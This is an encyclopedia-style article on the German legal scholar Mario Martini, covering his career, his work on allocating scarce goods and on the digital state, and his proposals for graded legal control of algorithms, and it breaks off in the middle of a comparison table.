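# Mario Martini: German public-law scholar and writer on the regulation of AI

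## Career, offices and main publications

Mario Martini (born 1969) is a German scholar of public law, which governs what the state may do and how it must treat its citizens. He holds the chair of public law and digitalisation at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which the German armed forces run. Since 2016 he has also headed a research programme on the digital state at the German Research Institute for Public Administration (FÖV) in Speyer. In 2018 and 2019 he sat on the Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government on data and algorithms. Most of his recent writing deals with the digitalisation of government and society, including the regulation of artificial intelligence.

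Martini took up his present post at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich in 2024. The university's welcome notice, *Prof. Mario Martini*, gives July as the starting month, while his staff profile, *Univ.-Prof. Dr. jur. Mario Martini*, gives October. The academic year begins in October, which may explain the difference.

### Education and habilitation

Martini studied law in Mainz and took his doctorate there with a thesis on environmental law. His publishers, including Duncker & Humblot, date the doctorate to 1999, while the University of the Bundeswehr Munich dates it to 2000. He may have passed the examination in 1999 and received the title in 2000, since German faculties usually confer it only once the thesis is in print.

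Martini wrote his habilitation thesis as a research assistant at Bucerius Law School, a private law school in Hamburg, under the public lawyer Jörn Axel Kämmerer. The habilitation is the qualification that German scholars have traditionally needed, after a doctorate, to teach their subject independently and apply for professorships. It requires a second, much larger thesis, which several professors assess, and an examination before the faculty. Other routes to a chair now exist, but law faculties still largely expect this one. Bucerius accepted Martini's thesis in autumn 2006. By the time it came out as a book in 2008, he was already acting holder of a chair in Speyer. He then held a professorship in constitutional and administrative law at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich until April 2010.

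### The thesis on markets and scarce goods

Martini's habilitation thesis, *Der Markt als Instrument hoheitlicher Verteilungslenkung* (Martini 2008; "The Market as an Instrument of Regulation" in the publisher's English), is his largest single publication, at more than 900 pages. It is not about computers, but it shows how he approaches a problem. It examines how the state should allocate things that are in short supply. Lawyers had long argued over whether the state may ration at all, because every limit on licences restricts someone's freedom, but they had paid far less attention to how officials then choose among the applicants.

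The shortages Martini has in mind have different causes. Radio frequencies are scarce by nature, and the state manages them on everyone's behalf. Taxi licences, import quotas and pollution permits are scarce because legislators cap them. University places and stalls at a town fair run short because public bodies cannot or will not provide more. The law has older methods for allocating all of these. Officials draw lots, serve whoever came first, go by length of waiting or compare the applicants' merits. When a right comes up for renewal, they often favour the previous holder, as when a town gives its market pitches to stallholders it regards as "known and proven".

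Economists object that none of these methods reliably gets a good to the person who can make the most of it, and that a price would. Some also read a duty of efficiency into the constitution. Martini tests that reading against several constitutional provisions, including the rule that public budgets must be economical and the principle of proportionality, and accepts it only in part. Much depends on how efficiency is defined. Under the strict definition, named after Vilfredo Pareto, a distribution is efficient if no change could benefit one person without harming another. Under the looser Kaldor-Hicks test, a change is efficient if the winners gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers, whether or not they do. A legislator who relies on the looser test can therefore call a result efficient even if it leaves some applicants with nothing, so the constitution's guarantee of equal treatment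 becomes relevant.

His chief example is Germany's 2000 auction of frequencies for third-generation mobile telephony (UMTS), which raised roughly 50 billion euros, far more than anyone had estimated. Several of the winning companies soon ran into financial difficulties. One of them, Mobilcom, sued over the allocation, withdrew the suit and later gave its frequencies back. The federal government and the states went to the Federal Constitutional Court over who should receive the money. Telephone companies also argued that the price they had paid included value-added tax they could reclaim, because a state that sells frequencies is acting as a business. The European Court of Justice rejected that argument in an Austrian case in June 2007, and Martini agrees with the ruling. He regards such an auction as an act of public authority even though money changes hands, and therefore as fully subject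 to the constitutional limits on that authority.

Martini spends much of the book working out those limits, drawing on auction theory. In an English auction the price rises until one bidder is left, and in a Dutch auction it falls until somebody accepts. In a sealed-bid auction the highest bidder wins and pays either its own bid or, in the version named after William Vickrey, the second-highest bid. A bidder in a Vickrey auction who knows what the good is worth to it has no reason to bid any other amount, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. A well-known theorem holds that all four formats raise the same revenue on average. It depends on the strong assumptions that bidders resemble one another, do not fear risk, do not collude and have enough money. Martini examines what follows for the law when each assumption fails. In his view, an auction delivers the promised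 efficiency only if its designers have adapted the procedure to actual conditions.

Martini thought the failure legal scholars had most neglected was what economists call the winner's curse, which arises when nobody knows what the good is worth. Suppose a licence will earn 100 million euros, and five companies guess its value at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 million. In a rising auction, the last rival drops out at 110 million, so the most optimistic company wins and pays ten million too much. In a private sale this is bad luck, but here the state has made the payment a condition for entering a trade, and freedom of occupation is a fundamental right. A public fee must also bear some relation to the value of what the payer receives. Martini therefore discusses at length whether the state must give money back when a price turns out to be wildly excessive.

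Bidders' unequal ability to pay is a second difficulty. A million euros means less to a rich company than to a poor one, so the highest bid may reflect wealth more than a good use for the licence. Discounts for weaker bidders, or licences that the state reserves for them, can reduce this problem. A government that earns money from a shortage also has a motive to create or prolong one. As safeguards, Martini discusses laws that tie the revenue to a fixed purpose, and he argues for letting applicants offer commitments that serve the public purpose behind the allocation, rather than money. Parliament must also set the essential rules itself rather than leave them to the authority that runs the sale.

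Martini argues that the state may use the market under certain conditions. He wrote in the preface that he wanted neither to preach salvation by the market nor to build a constitutional wall against economics, and he keeps to that position throughout. The last part of the book applies the same analysis to rights that their holders can resell, such as frequencies and carbon dioxide certificates. Christoph Engel reviewed the book in *Die Verwaltung* and Florian Becker in *Archiv des öffentlichen Rechts*, both in 2011. Here, as in his later work on algorithms, Martini takes a technique that promises better decisions, examines how it works and where it fails, and only then asks which safeguards the constitution requires.

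### Speyer and the research institute

Martini moved from Munich to the German University of Administrative Sciences Speyer, where he held the chair of administrative science, constitutional law, administrative law and European law until June 2024. Unusually, the university takes only students who already have a degree, and it prepares them for senior posts in the civil service. Many are trainee lawyers who spend a term there between their two state examinations. His students therefore included many people who would later apply administrative law or run the software that applies it. In April 2024, he and the data protection commissioners of Rhineland-Palatinate and Baden-Württemberg were academic leads of the university's *13. Speyerer Forum zur digitalen Lebenswelt* (2024), a two-day conference on artificial intelligence in public administration.

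The FÖV, now called the National Institute for Public Administration Germany (NIPAG) in English, is on the same campus. It began in 1962 as part of the university and became independent in 1976, according to NIPAG's *More than 60 years of successful research and consulting*. The federal government and the states jointly fund it. NIPAG reports having about 60 researchers, including economists and political scientists as well as lawyers. Their work is half research and half advice. For instance, they evaluate laws already in force, and a team in Berlin examines draft federal laws for their likely effect on young people.

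Martini's first post at the institute was coordinator of a research network, "The State in Web 2.0", from 2011 to 2015. He became head of the programme area on the transformation of the state in times of digitalisation in 2016, and deputy director in 2017. These dates come from *Prof. Dr. Mario Martini*, a profile by the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS), a research centre in Bochum. The programme area has since changed its name. NIPAG's *Digital transformation in the constitutional state* lists its four fields: digital administration across the levels of a federal state, the regulation of technologies that authorities use, data-based public services, and digital security.

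He kept the headship when he changed universities, and his Munich staff profile still lists it. It is less certain whether he remains deputy director, because the University of the Bundeswehr Munich described him as deputy director when it welcomed him in 2024 but lists only the headship in his staff profile.

### Advisory work

Martini's most important advisory post was on the Data Ethics Commission, which he joined in July 2018. The federal government had asked this group of experts for ethical guidelines and legislative proposals on data, algorithms and artificial intelligence, and they delivered their report in October 2019. The report's recommendations on algorithms are close to Martini's own proposals, so his membership matters in judging his influence.

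From November 2018 to April 2019, he was a fellow at the research centre in Bochum, according to CAIS's *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Mario Martini*. He has also given evidence at hearings of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, and of state parliaments, where parliamentary groups invite outside experts to comment on a bill or a policy question. These invitations are a sign of his standing, but they do not show whether the members followed his advice.

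### Books, commentaries and articles

The University of the Bundeswehr Munich credits Martini with more than 20 monographs and more than 100 journal articles. His most important book on AI regulation is *Blackbox Algorithmus* (Springer, 2019), which sets out his system of graded legal control and explains the reasoning for scholars. A shorter study from the same year, *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*, outlines such a system in 84 pages. He and Jonas Botta wrote *Nationale KI-Aufsicht* (2024), a 32-page paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a policy foundation, on how Germany should organise the supervision of AI. Both shorter texts are for people who draft laws or decide on them.

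His interest in the digital state predates these titles. In 2015 he and Saskia Fritzsche published a compendium on online citizen participation. He also edited *Digitalisierung in Recht, Politik und Verwaltung* (Digitalisation in Law, Politics and Administration) with Hermann Hill, a colleague at Speyer, and Dieter Kugelmann, the data protection commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate.

Martini has written a textbook on administrative law, whose concept his university calls innovative, and what the university describes as the first textbook on the law of digitalisation. He also writes and edits commentaries, which explain a statute article by article and which German judges, authorities and lawyers consult to find out what a provision means. In the commentary edited by Boris Paal and Daniel Pauly, he wrote on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU rule that restricts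 decisions based solely on automated processing. He edits a commentary on the EU's AI Act with Christiane Wendehorst, a Vienna law professor who co-chaired the Data Ethics Commission. Courts and officials are most likely to find his views on automated decisions in these two commentaries, since they can consult them without reading a monograph.

His articles cover many subjects, and most of the recent ones have co-authors. In 2012 he and Alexandra Albert wrote about the public grading of German care homes and how people search the results. In 2017 he published a general essay on how digitalisation transforms public administration, and he and Cornelius Wiesner analysed the constitutional amendment on access to online government services. A 2019 article with Thomas Kienle concerns Facebook accounts whose owners have died. Later articles cover police interception of messages on a suspect's own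 device, the cybersecurity of brain-computer interfaces, and cookie banners that steer users towards consent. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich lists among his 2025 publications an article on whether international human rights law allows states to hack back, and another on whether the law allows software that blocks manipulative website designs.

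## Research on the digital state

Since 2017, German law has expressly allowed public authorities to issue certain decisions without review by an official. Martini and his group at the FÖV came to focus much of their research on how the state may use its own software and data. They supported most new uses, usually on the condition that citizens could see what happened to their data and reach a human official.

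### Decisions without an official

Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when it may choose between outcomes, such as ordering the demolition of an unauthorised building or tolerating it. It has a margin of assessment when the courts only partly review how it applies a standard, as with examination grades.

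A 2016 law on tax procedure added the section to the Act and added section 155(4), on tax assessments, to the Fiscal Code. As *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* notes, the same law made clear that the authority's duty to investigate the facts also covers automated procedures. An authority must therefore consider relevant information from a citizen even if the program has no field for it.

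Discretionary decisions are hard to automate because a program applies criteria fixed in advance, while an official with discretion must consider the particular case. An official who doesn't realise they have a choice makes a legal error, even if the result would have been permissible. Software that ordered the demolition of every unauthorised building would repeat that error each time. Decisions without discretion can also be hard to automate, because a claim may depend on a fact that somebody has to check on site.

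Income tax suits the method better. An employee files a return electronically, and the tax office already holds wage data from the employer and contribution data from the health insurer. The software compares the figures and calculates the tax, and a risk management system flags returns for review before the notice goes out. Under section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code, officials must check the flagged returns and a random sample, and they can select others themselves. A taxpayer can also have an official review the return by using the free-text field for information that does not fit the form. The official may ask for receipts. If no review is triggered, the computer issues the notice. Either way, the taxpayer has a month to object, and the office must then re-examine the whole case. The tax authorities keep details of the filters secret where publishing them could endanger even-handed taxation,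 because people could keep their claims just below a threshold.

Martini and David Nink, a member of his team, discussed automated administrative procedures in their 2017 article *Wenn Maschinen entscheiden* ("When Machines Decide"). Martini relied on the article that June in his written answers to the Bundestag, *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch „Moderner Staat“* (Martini, 2017). He demanded that anyone facing an automated procedure be able to call in a caseworker "of flesh and blood" and present their side. He considered an administration without these safeguards incompatible with society's values and with Article 22 GDPR.

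The second half of that argument depends on how one reads the article. It lets national law authorise automated decisions if that law contains suitable safeguards, but does not specify what they must be. It expressly guarantees human intervention only for decisions based on a contract or consent. The regulation's preamble, however, mentions human intervention as a safeguard, which supports Martini's reading. In tax cases, the right to object may already satisfy much of his demand. Dorothea Mund (2022) later derived a right to a human decision from fundamental rights and the constitution's rules on how the state is organised, in *Das Recht auf menschliche Entscheidung*.

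Martini suggested that public authorities use AI, such as chatbots to advise citizens and intelligent software to manage public infrastructure, provided that they tested these tools thoroughly.

### Five applications under existing law

Three years later his group examined a wider range of software, including programs that only advise a human. In *Automatisch erlaubt?* ("Automatically Permitted?"), published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, Martini, Botta and colleagues (2020) assessed whether German and European law allowed five much-discussed applications, some of them already in use abroad.

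| Application | Legal test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating university places | Applicants' constitutional right to a fair share in the available places | Permissible in principle. The legislature must set the criteria, which may not disadvantage applicants without justification, for instance by home address or sex. Full automation needs an express statutory basis. |
| Advising students, as the American program eAdvisor does | State higher education law and the GDPR, especially its rule that data may serve only specified purposes | Permissible only if state law leaves universities free to decide who gives advice and data protection law covers the processing. Universities may not link student data without limit. |
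| Predicting crime | The right to informational self-determination, meaning control over the use of one's own data | Forecasts for areas, using anonymised data, generally fall outside data protection law. Police lists that give citizens risk scores, as in the United States, would be unlawful. |
| Supporting criminal judges, as the American risk-prediction system COMPAS does | Judicial independence, the right to the judge whom the law assigns, and a fair trial | Permissible only if the output does not bind the judge in law or in practice, the system is transparent, and it does not rely on characteristics such as origin, religion or sex. |
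| Companies' analysis of social networks | Consent, the user's own publication of the data, or a balancing of interests under the GDPR | Permissible with clear consent, and generally where users have obviously made the information public. Otherwise the company's interest must outweigh the user's. |

The first application involves a subject Martini had covered in his habilitation thesis, and the conclusion is similar. The state may use the technique, but parliament has to decide who deserves a place.

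In policing, the study's conclusion depends on whether the software assesses a neighbourhood or a person. At the time of the study, German police used such software only to forecast burglaries. According to the study, scoring an individual intrudes so deeply into private life that the aim of preventing crime could not justify it.

In the courtroom example, Article 22's ban on fully automated decisions does not apply, because the judge who receives the risk score still makes the decision. Yet people tend to trust a machine's output, which psychologists call automation bias, and a judge might follow the score almost every time. Martini and colleagues found that the GDPR had no sufficiently clear rules for software that supports decisions. They called on the EU to close this gap soon, because the regulation largely harmonises data protection across the EU and left Germany little room to add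 rules of its own.

### Online access to the administration

Martini's work on digital infrastructure begins with German federalism, under which the states and municipalities carry out most administrative tasks. They had long built their own computer systems, often with incompatible standards. In his 2017 answers to the Bundestag, Martini described the result as an upside-down pyramid, with the fewest online services in the states and municipalities, where people needed them most. Germans dealt with an authority only about 1.7 times a year on average, so many forgot the website and password between uses.

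Article 91c(5) of the Basic Law, which parliament added in 2017, lets the federation regulate shared online access to federal and state services with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments. The Online Access Act, which used this power, required authorities to offer their services electronically through a network of linked portals by the end of 2022, according to a committee paper of the Deutscher Bundestag.

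Martini called the amendment and the Act a milestone, but he thought the Act went too far. An early draft had exempted services unsuitable for digitalisation, but the final version did not, so a small municipality might have to build an online procedure that hardly anyone used. He asked for transitional rules, exemptions or lasting subsidies, and proposed a joint federal and state centre to develop common components. He and Cornelius Wiesner raised a similar doubt in the title of their article on the amendment, which CAIS lists, asking whether it was a quantum leap or too short a jump.

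The authorities missed the 2022 deadline. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) complained that Article 91c still severely restricted direct federal funding of joint projects. It wanted the body that coordinates federal and state IT to take binding decisions by qualified majority.

To get citizens to use the services, Martini favoured open incentives such as faster processing or lower fees for online applications. These disadvantage older people, people with less formal education and people with poor internet connections. He accepted that this was unequal treatment but thought it generally justifiable, because paper applications take the administration more time. Hardship clauses would protect individuals. His argument is stronger for fees than for speed, since someone who urgently needs a permit may suffer more from a long wait than from a small charge.

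### Registers and identification numbers

A good website helps little if citizens must keep supplying documents that the state already has. According to the federal government's bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung und Verwendung einer Identifikationsnummer* (2020), Germany has about 220 public registers, whose entries are partly duplicated or inconsistent. Martini supported the "once-only" principle, under which authorities reuse information instead of asking for it again. Such reuse conflicts with the data protection rule that data should be used only for specified purposes. He argued that the GDPR lets national legislators relax that rule within limits, and that citizens should in return be able to decide in advance which authority receives which data, and to see who retrieved them, when and why.

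Reusing data requires certainty that two records concern the same person. Martini, David Wagner and Michael Wenzel wrote a legal opinion on a common identification number for *Mehr Leistung für Bürger und Unternehmen* (2017), a McKinsey report that the government's advisory council on bureaucracy had commissioned. The parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, later set out the opinion's reasoning in *Einführung einer registerübergreifenden einheitlichen Identifikationsnummer* (2020).

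Article 87 GDPR allows states to introduce such numbers. According to the opinion, however, it does not allow authorities to exchange all the data attached to the numbers. Otherwise, a government could escape the GDPR's limits by attaching a number to everything it knew about a person. Each transfer of data therefore needs its own legal basis.

The most serious objection comes from the Federal Constitutional Court's census judgment of 1983. The court feared that the state could combine scattered records into a profile of a person, and it called a uniform identifier for all registers a decisive step towards cataloguing the citizen's whole personality. Many data protection authorities and scholars concluded that the constitution forbids such an identifier outright. Martini, Wagner and Wenzel read the judgment as directed mainly against the profile. In their view, an identifier is unconstitutional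 only if it leads to a profile, and effective technical, organisational and legal barriers can prevent that. Others who share this view add that modern databases can produce profiles even without a common identifier.

The opinion's three authors viewed Austria's solution favourably. Each person in Austria has a secret root number, and an irreversible calculation turns it into a different number for each area of government. A tax official therefore can't use the number on a person's tax file to look up their health records. The authors thought this system interfered less with fundamental rights than a number in open use, and that it would reduce the damage from a leak.

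The German government still chose an open number. Its 2020 draft extended the existing tax number to 51 further registers, including those for residents, health insurance and criminal records. The government cited the cost of reorganising the registers as one reason against the Austrian model. In its *Stellungnahme der Humanistischen Union zum Registermodernisierungsgesetz* (2020), the civil rights association Humanistische Union objected that a tax number would become a general personal identifier. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste rated the intrusion as severe and could not predict how the Constitutional Court would rule. They also noted that the draft did not expressly ban using the number to build profiles.

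Parliament passed the law in 2021. The draft had included a "data cockpit" where citizens can see how authorities have used their number to retrieve data, much like the record of access Martini had wanted. His argument supports a common number in principle, but it supports the German version less strongly because that version lacks the separation he and his co-authors valued in Austria.

In 2025 Martini wrote about public registers again in *FDO-Integration in die öffentliche Registerlandschaft*, a contribution written with Tom Schuchort and published by acatech, the German academy of engineering. FDO usually stands for "FAIR digital object", a package of data with a permanent identifier and a machine-readable description.

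### Data from cities and municipal companies

Sensors in streets, buses and power networks also give municipalities data. Martini saw clear benefits, since a city with real-time traffic data can match public transport to demand, but he warned that such a city could end up spying on its residents. In 2017 he contrasted Rio de Janeiro, whose operations centre was closed to outside scrutiny, with Helsinki and Hamburg, which aimed to combine digital infrastructure with open data.

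In his fellowship project at CAIS in 2018 and 2019, Martini examined who should control municipal data. Residents have rights over information about themselves, while the private companies that run services for a town want exclusive use of the data and protection for their business secrets. If the town signs a contract on the companies' terms, it may lose access to information about its own streets. Martini wanted to develop a licensing model setting out who may use the data and on what conditions, as the basis for a law on municipal data. He had already suggested that authorities buying software count compatible standards in a bidder's favour and, between equally good products, prefer open-source software to avoid permanent dependence on one supplier.

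Many towns own companies that provide water, energy and transport. In 2025 Martini, Nik Roeingh and David Wagner wrote about how the Data Use Act applies to these companies. The Act governs the reuse of public-sector data and implements an EU directive on open data. The directive gives public companies more freedom than it gives authorities, because they can decide whether to release data for reuse, but it sets conditions once they do.

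### Security powers

Martini has sometimes argued for wider state powers. In 2017 the Bundestag deleted a provision that had let federal authorities process generally accessible data, which they needed to monitor social networks. He thought the legislators had not realised how far the deletion went and asked them to restore the provision. Authorities could use such monitoring to prepare for large events, fight crime or learn what citizens wanted from a project.

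In 2021, Martini and Sarah Fröhlingsdorf wrote about the interception of messages on a suspect's own device. The Constitutional Court distinguishes between intercepting a current conversation and searching the whole device, which intrudes more deeply and must meet stricter conditions. The police must therefore ensure that a tool for intercepting conversations cannot also search the device.

Martini's 2025 article with Roland Klein concerns "hackbacks", in which a state responds to a cyberattack by intruding into computers abroad. German politicians had argued about hackbacks for years, and in July 2020 the Social Democrats, then the junior partner in government, stopped plans for a law because they doubted that it would comply with international law, according to Verfassungsblog's *Hacking Back and International Law* (2020). Much of international law concerns what states owe each other, above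 all respect for the sovereignty of the country where the computer is located, but Martini and Klein examine hackbacks under international human rights law, which protects individuals.

The European Convention on Human Rights binds a state only towards people within its "jurisdiction". The European Court of Human Rights has linked this mainly to territory or physical control, and an intrusion over a network fits neither easily. If the Convention does apply, reading or deleting someone's data interferes with their right to private life. The state then needs a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and the measure must be necessary and proportionate. Proportionality is hard to show when the computer belongs to a bystander whose system the attackers have misused. Permission from the other government would not be enough, since the rights belong to the person affected.

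In March 2026, the German Interior Ministry proposed making the Federal Criminal Police Office the central authority for cyber defence. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026) objected that the constitution gives the office little scope for this role, and that the draft would permit deep intrusions for little gain in security.

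## His case for graded control of algorithms

Martini argues that the more severely software can affect people's fundamental rights, the more strictly the state should control it. He first set out the argument at length in *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* (2017), a journal article from a project funded by the Federal Ministry of Justice. *Blackbox Algorithmus* (2019) gives the full legal reasoning. In May 2019 he drew on both in *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*, an opinion for the vzbv, the umbrella organisation of Germany's consumer associations. The opinion covers software that makes decisions alone and software that only prepares them for a human.

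### Why individuals cannot protect themselves

Martini starts from the problem that software is opaque. A person who is refused a loan can judge the decision only if they know which data the program used and how it weighted them, but trade secrecy usually protects the code. Even the developers of a neural network, which derives its own rules from examples, often cannot explain why it produced a result.

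Opacity makes discrimination hard to detect. These programs can discriminate without anyone intending it, because they look for correlations and assess individuals by the groups they resemble. Martini gives the example of someone in Neukölln, a poorer part of Berlin, who gets worse credit terms than an equally solvent person in wealthy Charlottenburg. A program may also find that a company's best-rated employees work long hours, and then score women lower because they more often work part-time.

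Martini doubts that customers can always escape a bad program by going to a competitor. A company with more data predicts its customers' wishes better, which attracts more users and brings in more data. This can keep new competitors out of the market. Some of these companies also select the news that people read, which gives them power over public opinion.

Data protection law relies heavily on consent, but Martini thinks consent fails in practice. People say they value privacy but accept terms they have not read, because reading them takes more time than it seems worth. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 students in which many gave away their friends' email addresses for a free pizza. He concludes that the law should treat data protection partly as a collective good that authorities defend on everyone's behalf.

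Martini's argument is strongest when these points are taken together. More disclosure could address opacity, but people who cannot understand the disclosure, prove a violation or change provider need someone else to check the software for them. Martini had less evidence of how often harm occurred. He conceded in 2017 that fears of abuse were more common than actual violations, which was one of his reasons for opposing a general ban.

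### The COMPAS example

His most serious example of discrimination was COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. Martini wrote that it overstated the risk for Black offenders, and that the gap between forecast and actual reoffending was twice as large for them as for white offenders.

He relied on a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica. Its reporters compared the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

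Northpointe, which made COMPAS, objected that ProPublica had used the wrong test. It argued that a score is fair if it means the same for everyone, and that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Researchers including Jon Kleinberg and Alexandra Chouldechova then showed that an imperfect score generally cannot pass both tests if the groups reoffend at different rates.

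Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A program flags 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second, and 60% of those it flags in each group reoffend. The program is fair by Northpointe's test. But it wrongly flags 40% of the people in the first group who do not reoffend (200 of 500), compared with 10% in the second (80 of 800).

Martini's summary blurs this distinction. ProPublica found a twofold difference in how often people were wrongly flagged, while Northpointe measured something closer to a general gap between forecast and outcome. The case still supports his view that such software needs public control, because somebody has to decide which errors are acceptable. An inspector also cannot test for discrimination until the law specifies which measure to use.

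### Before a system goes into use

The GDPR requires companies to tell people about fully automated decisions. Martini wanted this duty to cover all software that seriously affects fundamental rights, including programs that only advise a human. He proposed simple symbols, since people would ignore another paragraph of small print. He also suggested a traffic-light system similar to the energy labels on household appliances.

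Operators of sensitive software would also have to assess its likely consequences in advance. The GDPR already requires such an assessment for risky data processing, but it covers only the consequences for data protection. Martini wanted the assessment to also cover dangers to health and property. Operators would publish the results, possibly in a public register, with exceptions for legitimate secrets.

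Prior approval is the most intrusive of these measures, and his position on it changed. In 2017 he proposed an "Algorithmen-TÜV", named after the organisations that inspect German cars. Inspectors would examine the code, the data and the way a system learned. He thought prior approval should in principle be compulsory for software used by public authorities, while companies would need it only in especially sensitive fields or where serious harm was possible.

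Two years later he wrote that prior approval usually goes too far, because the paperwork can hold back useful products. He now thought it could be appropriate for software that helps authorities award benefits, such as university places or subsidies, and for products that could seriously injure people, such as care robots. His case for checking authorities' software was therefore much narrower than before, but he added one new category, software that could substantially affect elections or public debate.

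He also concluded that the GDPR did not allow Germany to introduce its own general approval requirement for data processing. Germany could still require approval for medical software in order to protect health.

### While the system is running

The 2019 opinion gives much more weight to statistical validity than the article did. An operator would have to prove that each criterion in its model was relevant to the prediction and legally permissible. The standard would rise with the possible harm. A good model would also show how uncertain its results were. A website might, for instance, wrongly infer from slow mouse movements that a customer is dissatisfied, when the customer is only tired or has an old computer.

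The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt had proposed letting individuals challenge such inferences. Martini preferred supervision by an authority, arguing that nobody has a general right to be seen in a particular way, and that an authority can examine the whole model while an individual sees only one result. This fits his view that individuals are poorly placed to check software, although relying on an authority leaves them dependent on how active it is.

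Operators would also need a risk management system that looks for errors and calls in a human when it finds signs of them. Above a certain size and level of risk, they would have to appoint someone who understands statistics and computer science to be responsible for the system. Martini compared this role to an actuary's in an insurance company.

Operators would keep logs of what their programs did so that violations could be proved. Martini acknowledged that this could be extremely expensive for systems that learn or run on many connected computers. In 2019 he therefore suggested letting operators of less sensitive software decide how much to record. If a customer sued and presented signs of a violation, an operator without adequate logs would bear the risk of being unable to disprove it.

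Authorities could use control algorithms, which search a system's results for anomalies. Such a program estimates which factors influence the decisions most and compares them with the operator's claims. The opinion added a technical interface through which the authority could test the version actually in use at any time. Consumer associations would not get direct access, because their tests might reveal trade secrets or disrupt the system. They could, however, force the authority to test the system if they presented evidence of a violation.

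Martini also wanted to close gaps in the General Equal Treatment Act, Germany's main anti-discrimination law, which covers only certain areas, such as employment and everyday mass transactions. In 2017 he considered extending it to all unequal treatment between private parties resulting from algorithmic data analysis. In 2019 he still listed that option but urged caution, because some people had abused the Act by applying for jobs only to claim compensation. As an alternative, he suggested adding individual areas, such as consumer contracts based on scoring, or particular techniques, such as facial recognition.

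### After a decision

Martini argued that people affected by a sensitive decision should receive reasons for it, whether software made the decision alone or assisted a human. In 2017 he imagined a "digital package leaflet", like the one that comes with medicines, to explain the result in simple language. A duty to give reasons would be a considerable change, since private parties in Germany do not normally have to explain why they refuse a contract. He justified it by the unusual errors that software makes, especially when it treats a coincidence in the data as meaningful. The duty would apply only where such errors could seriously affect someone's rights.

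If the person goes to court, they will find it hard to prove what happened inside the program. Martini proposed that they need only present facts making it more likely than not that the software had used an impermissible factor. The operator would then have to rebut this, for example with its logs. German law already eases the burden of proof for some patients who sue their doctors and for people injured by defective products.

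He supported strict liability for a few uses, such as care robots. Under strict liability, operators pay for damage even if they did nothing wrong. He limited it to uses that threaten especially serious harm, above all to life and health. In the 2017 article he combined it with compulsory insurance, so that victims could still be compensated if the company went bankrupt.

Many violations harm each person too little to justify a lawsuit. Martini therefore wanted consumer associations to be able to sue over unlawful algorithms without waiting for an individual case. Competitors could also send formal warnings, since they have the expertise and a commercial motive. By 2019 he wanted to cap the fees for these warnings, because law firms might otherwise turn them into a business.

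### Source code and voluntary rules

Although opacity is central to his argument, Martini rejects a general duty to publish source code. Most people could not read the code, and even an expert would learn little from a neural network's code because the decision patterns come from training. Publication could also destroy a company's trade secrets. He would instead give the people affected an explanation of how the system decides, and let authorities and courts inspect the code confidentially when necessary.

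He was also sceptical of voluntary promises, which he thought companies often used as a fig leaf. He proposed instead an "Algorithmic Responsibility Codex", modelled on the German Corporate Governance Code. Under that code's "comply or explain" approach, listed companies do not have to follow the code, but they must declare every year whether they do and explain any departures.

A commission including companies, consumer associations and researchers would write a code of rules for algorithms. Providers of sensitive software would declare online whether they follow it and could be fined for false declarations. The weakness is that a company could openly reject a rule and rely on customers not to notice. Martini doubts that customers read privacy notices, so journalists, associations and competitors would probably have to read the declarations for the code to work.

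### How he grades the duties

Applying all these duties to every program would be expensive and mostly pointless. Martini examined several simple thresholds and found none sufficient. A company's number of employees is a poor guide to what its software does. Turnover is also a poor guide to risk, since the data firm Cambridge Analytica threatened many people's privacy without earning billions. How widely a product is used is not enough either, because millions of people may use a harmless calculator app, while 80 robots that transport chemicals can be much more dangerous.

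His main measure is fundamental-rights sensitivity. It depends on how likely and severe the harm is, which rights are at stake, and whether the software can exclude people from important parts of life. It is higher when sensitive data, such as health records, are involved or when people lack alternatives.

The scheme begins with a list of harmless applications that need no additional control. A public body then classifies typical uses of the remaining software as having low, considerable or high sensitivity. An operator can apply for a lower classification if it takes precautions such as anonymising data, encrypting it strongly or using synthetic data. It must prove that the precautions work, and the authority must confirm the change.

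The government could update the details by regulation as technology changed, while parliament would have to decide the essential questions. Experts could advise but not make binding rules, since the constitution reserves that power for public bodies.

The downgrade gives companies a reason to build safer products, but most of Martini's examples protect privacy and do less against other harms. A program trained on anonymised data can still discriminate, and removing information about ethnic origin can make the discrimination harder to detect.

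The vzbv had already published another proposal that January, *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, by the computer scientists Krafft and Zweig (2019). It places systems on a matrix according to their potential harm to individuals and society and how easily people can get a second assessment. Product recommendations carry little risk because customers can ignore them or use another shop. A state score for citizens' behaviour, such as the one Krafft and Zweig expected China to introduce, could do great harm and leaves citizens no alternative.

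They also emphasised the setting in which people use a system. A survey found that 35% of Ryanair passengers who did not pay extra for seats sat apart from their group, compared with an average of 18% across airlines. According to a later aviation study, separated families might move towards each other in an evacuation and block the exits. Until then, the seating had seemed only an annoyance. Such a risk is easy to miss in a scheme like Martini's, which first classifies typical applications in the abstract.

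The Data Ethics Commission, whose 16 members included Martini, proposed five levels in October 2019. The table lists the levels of all three schemes from least to most strict, though levels in the same row are not exact equivalents.

| Martini | Krafft and Zweig | Data Ethics Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt: no additional control | Class 0: no technical requirements | Level 1: no special measures |
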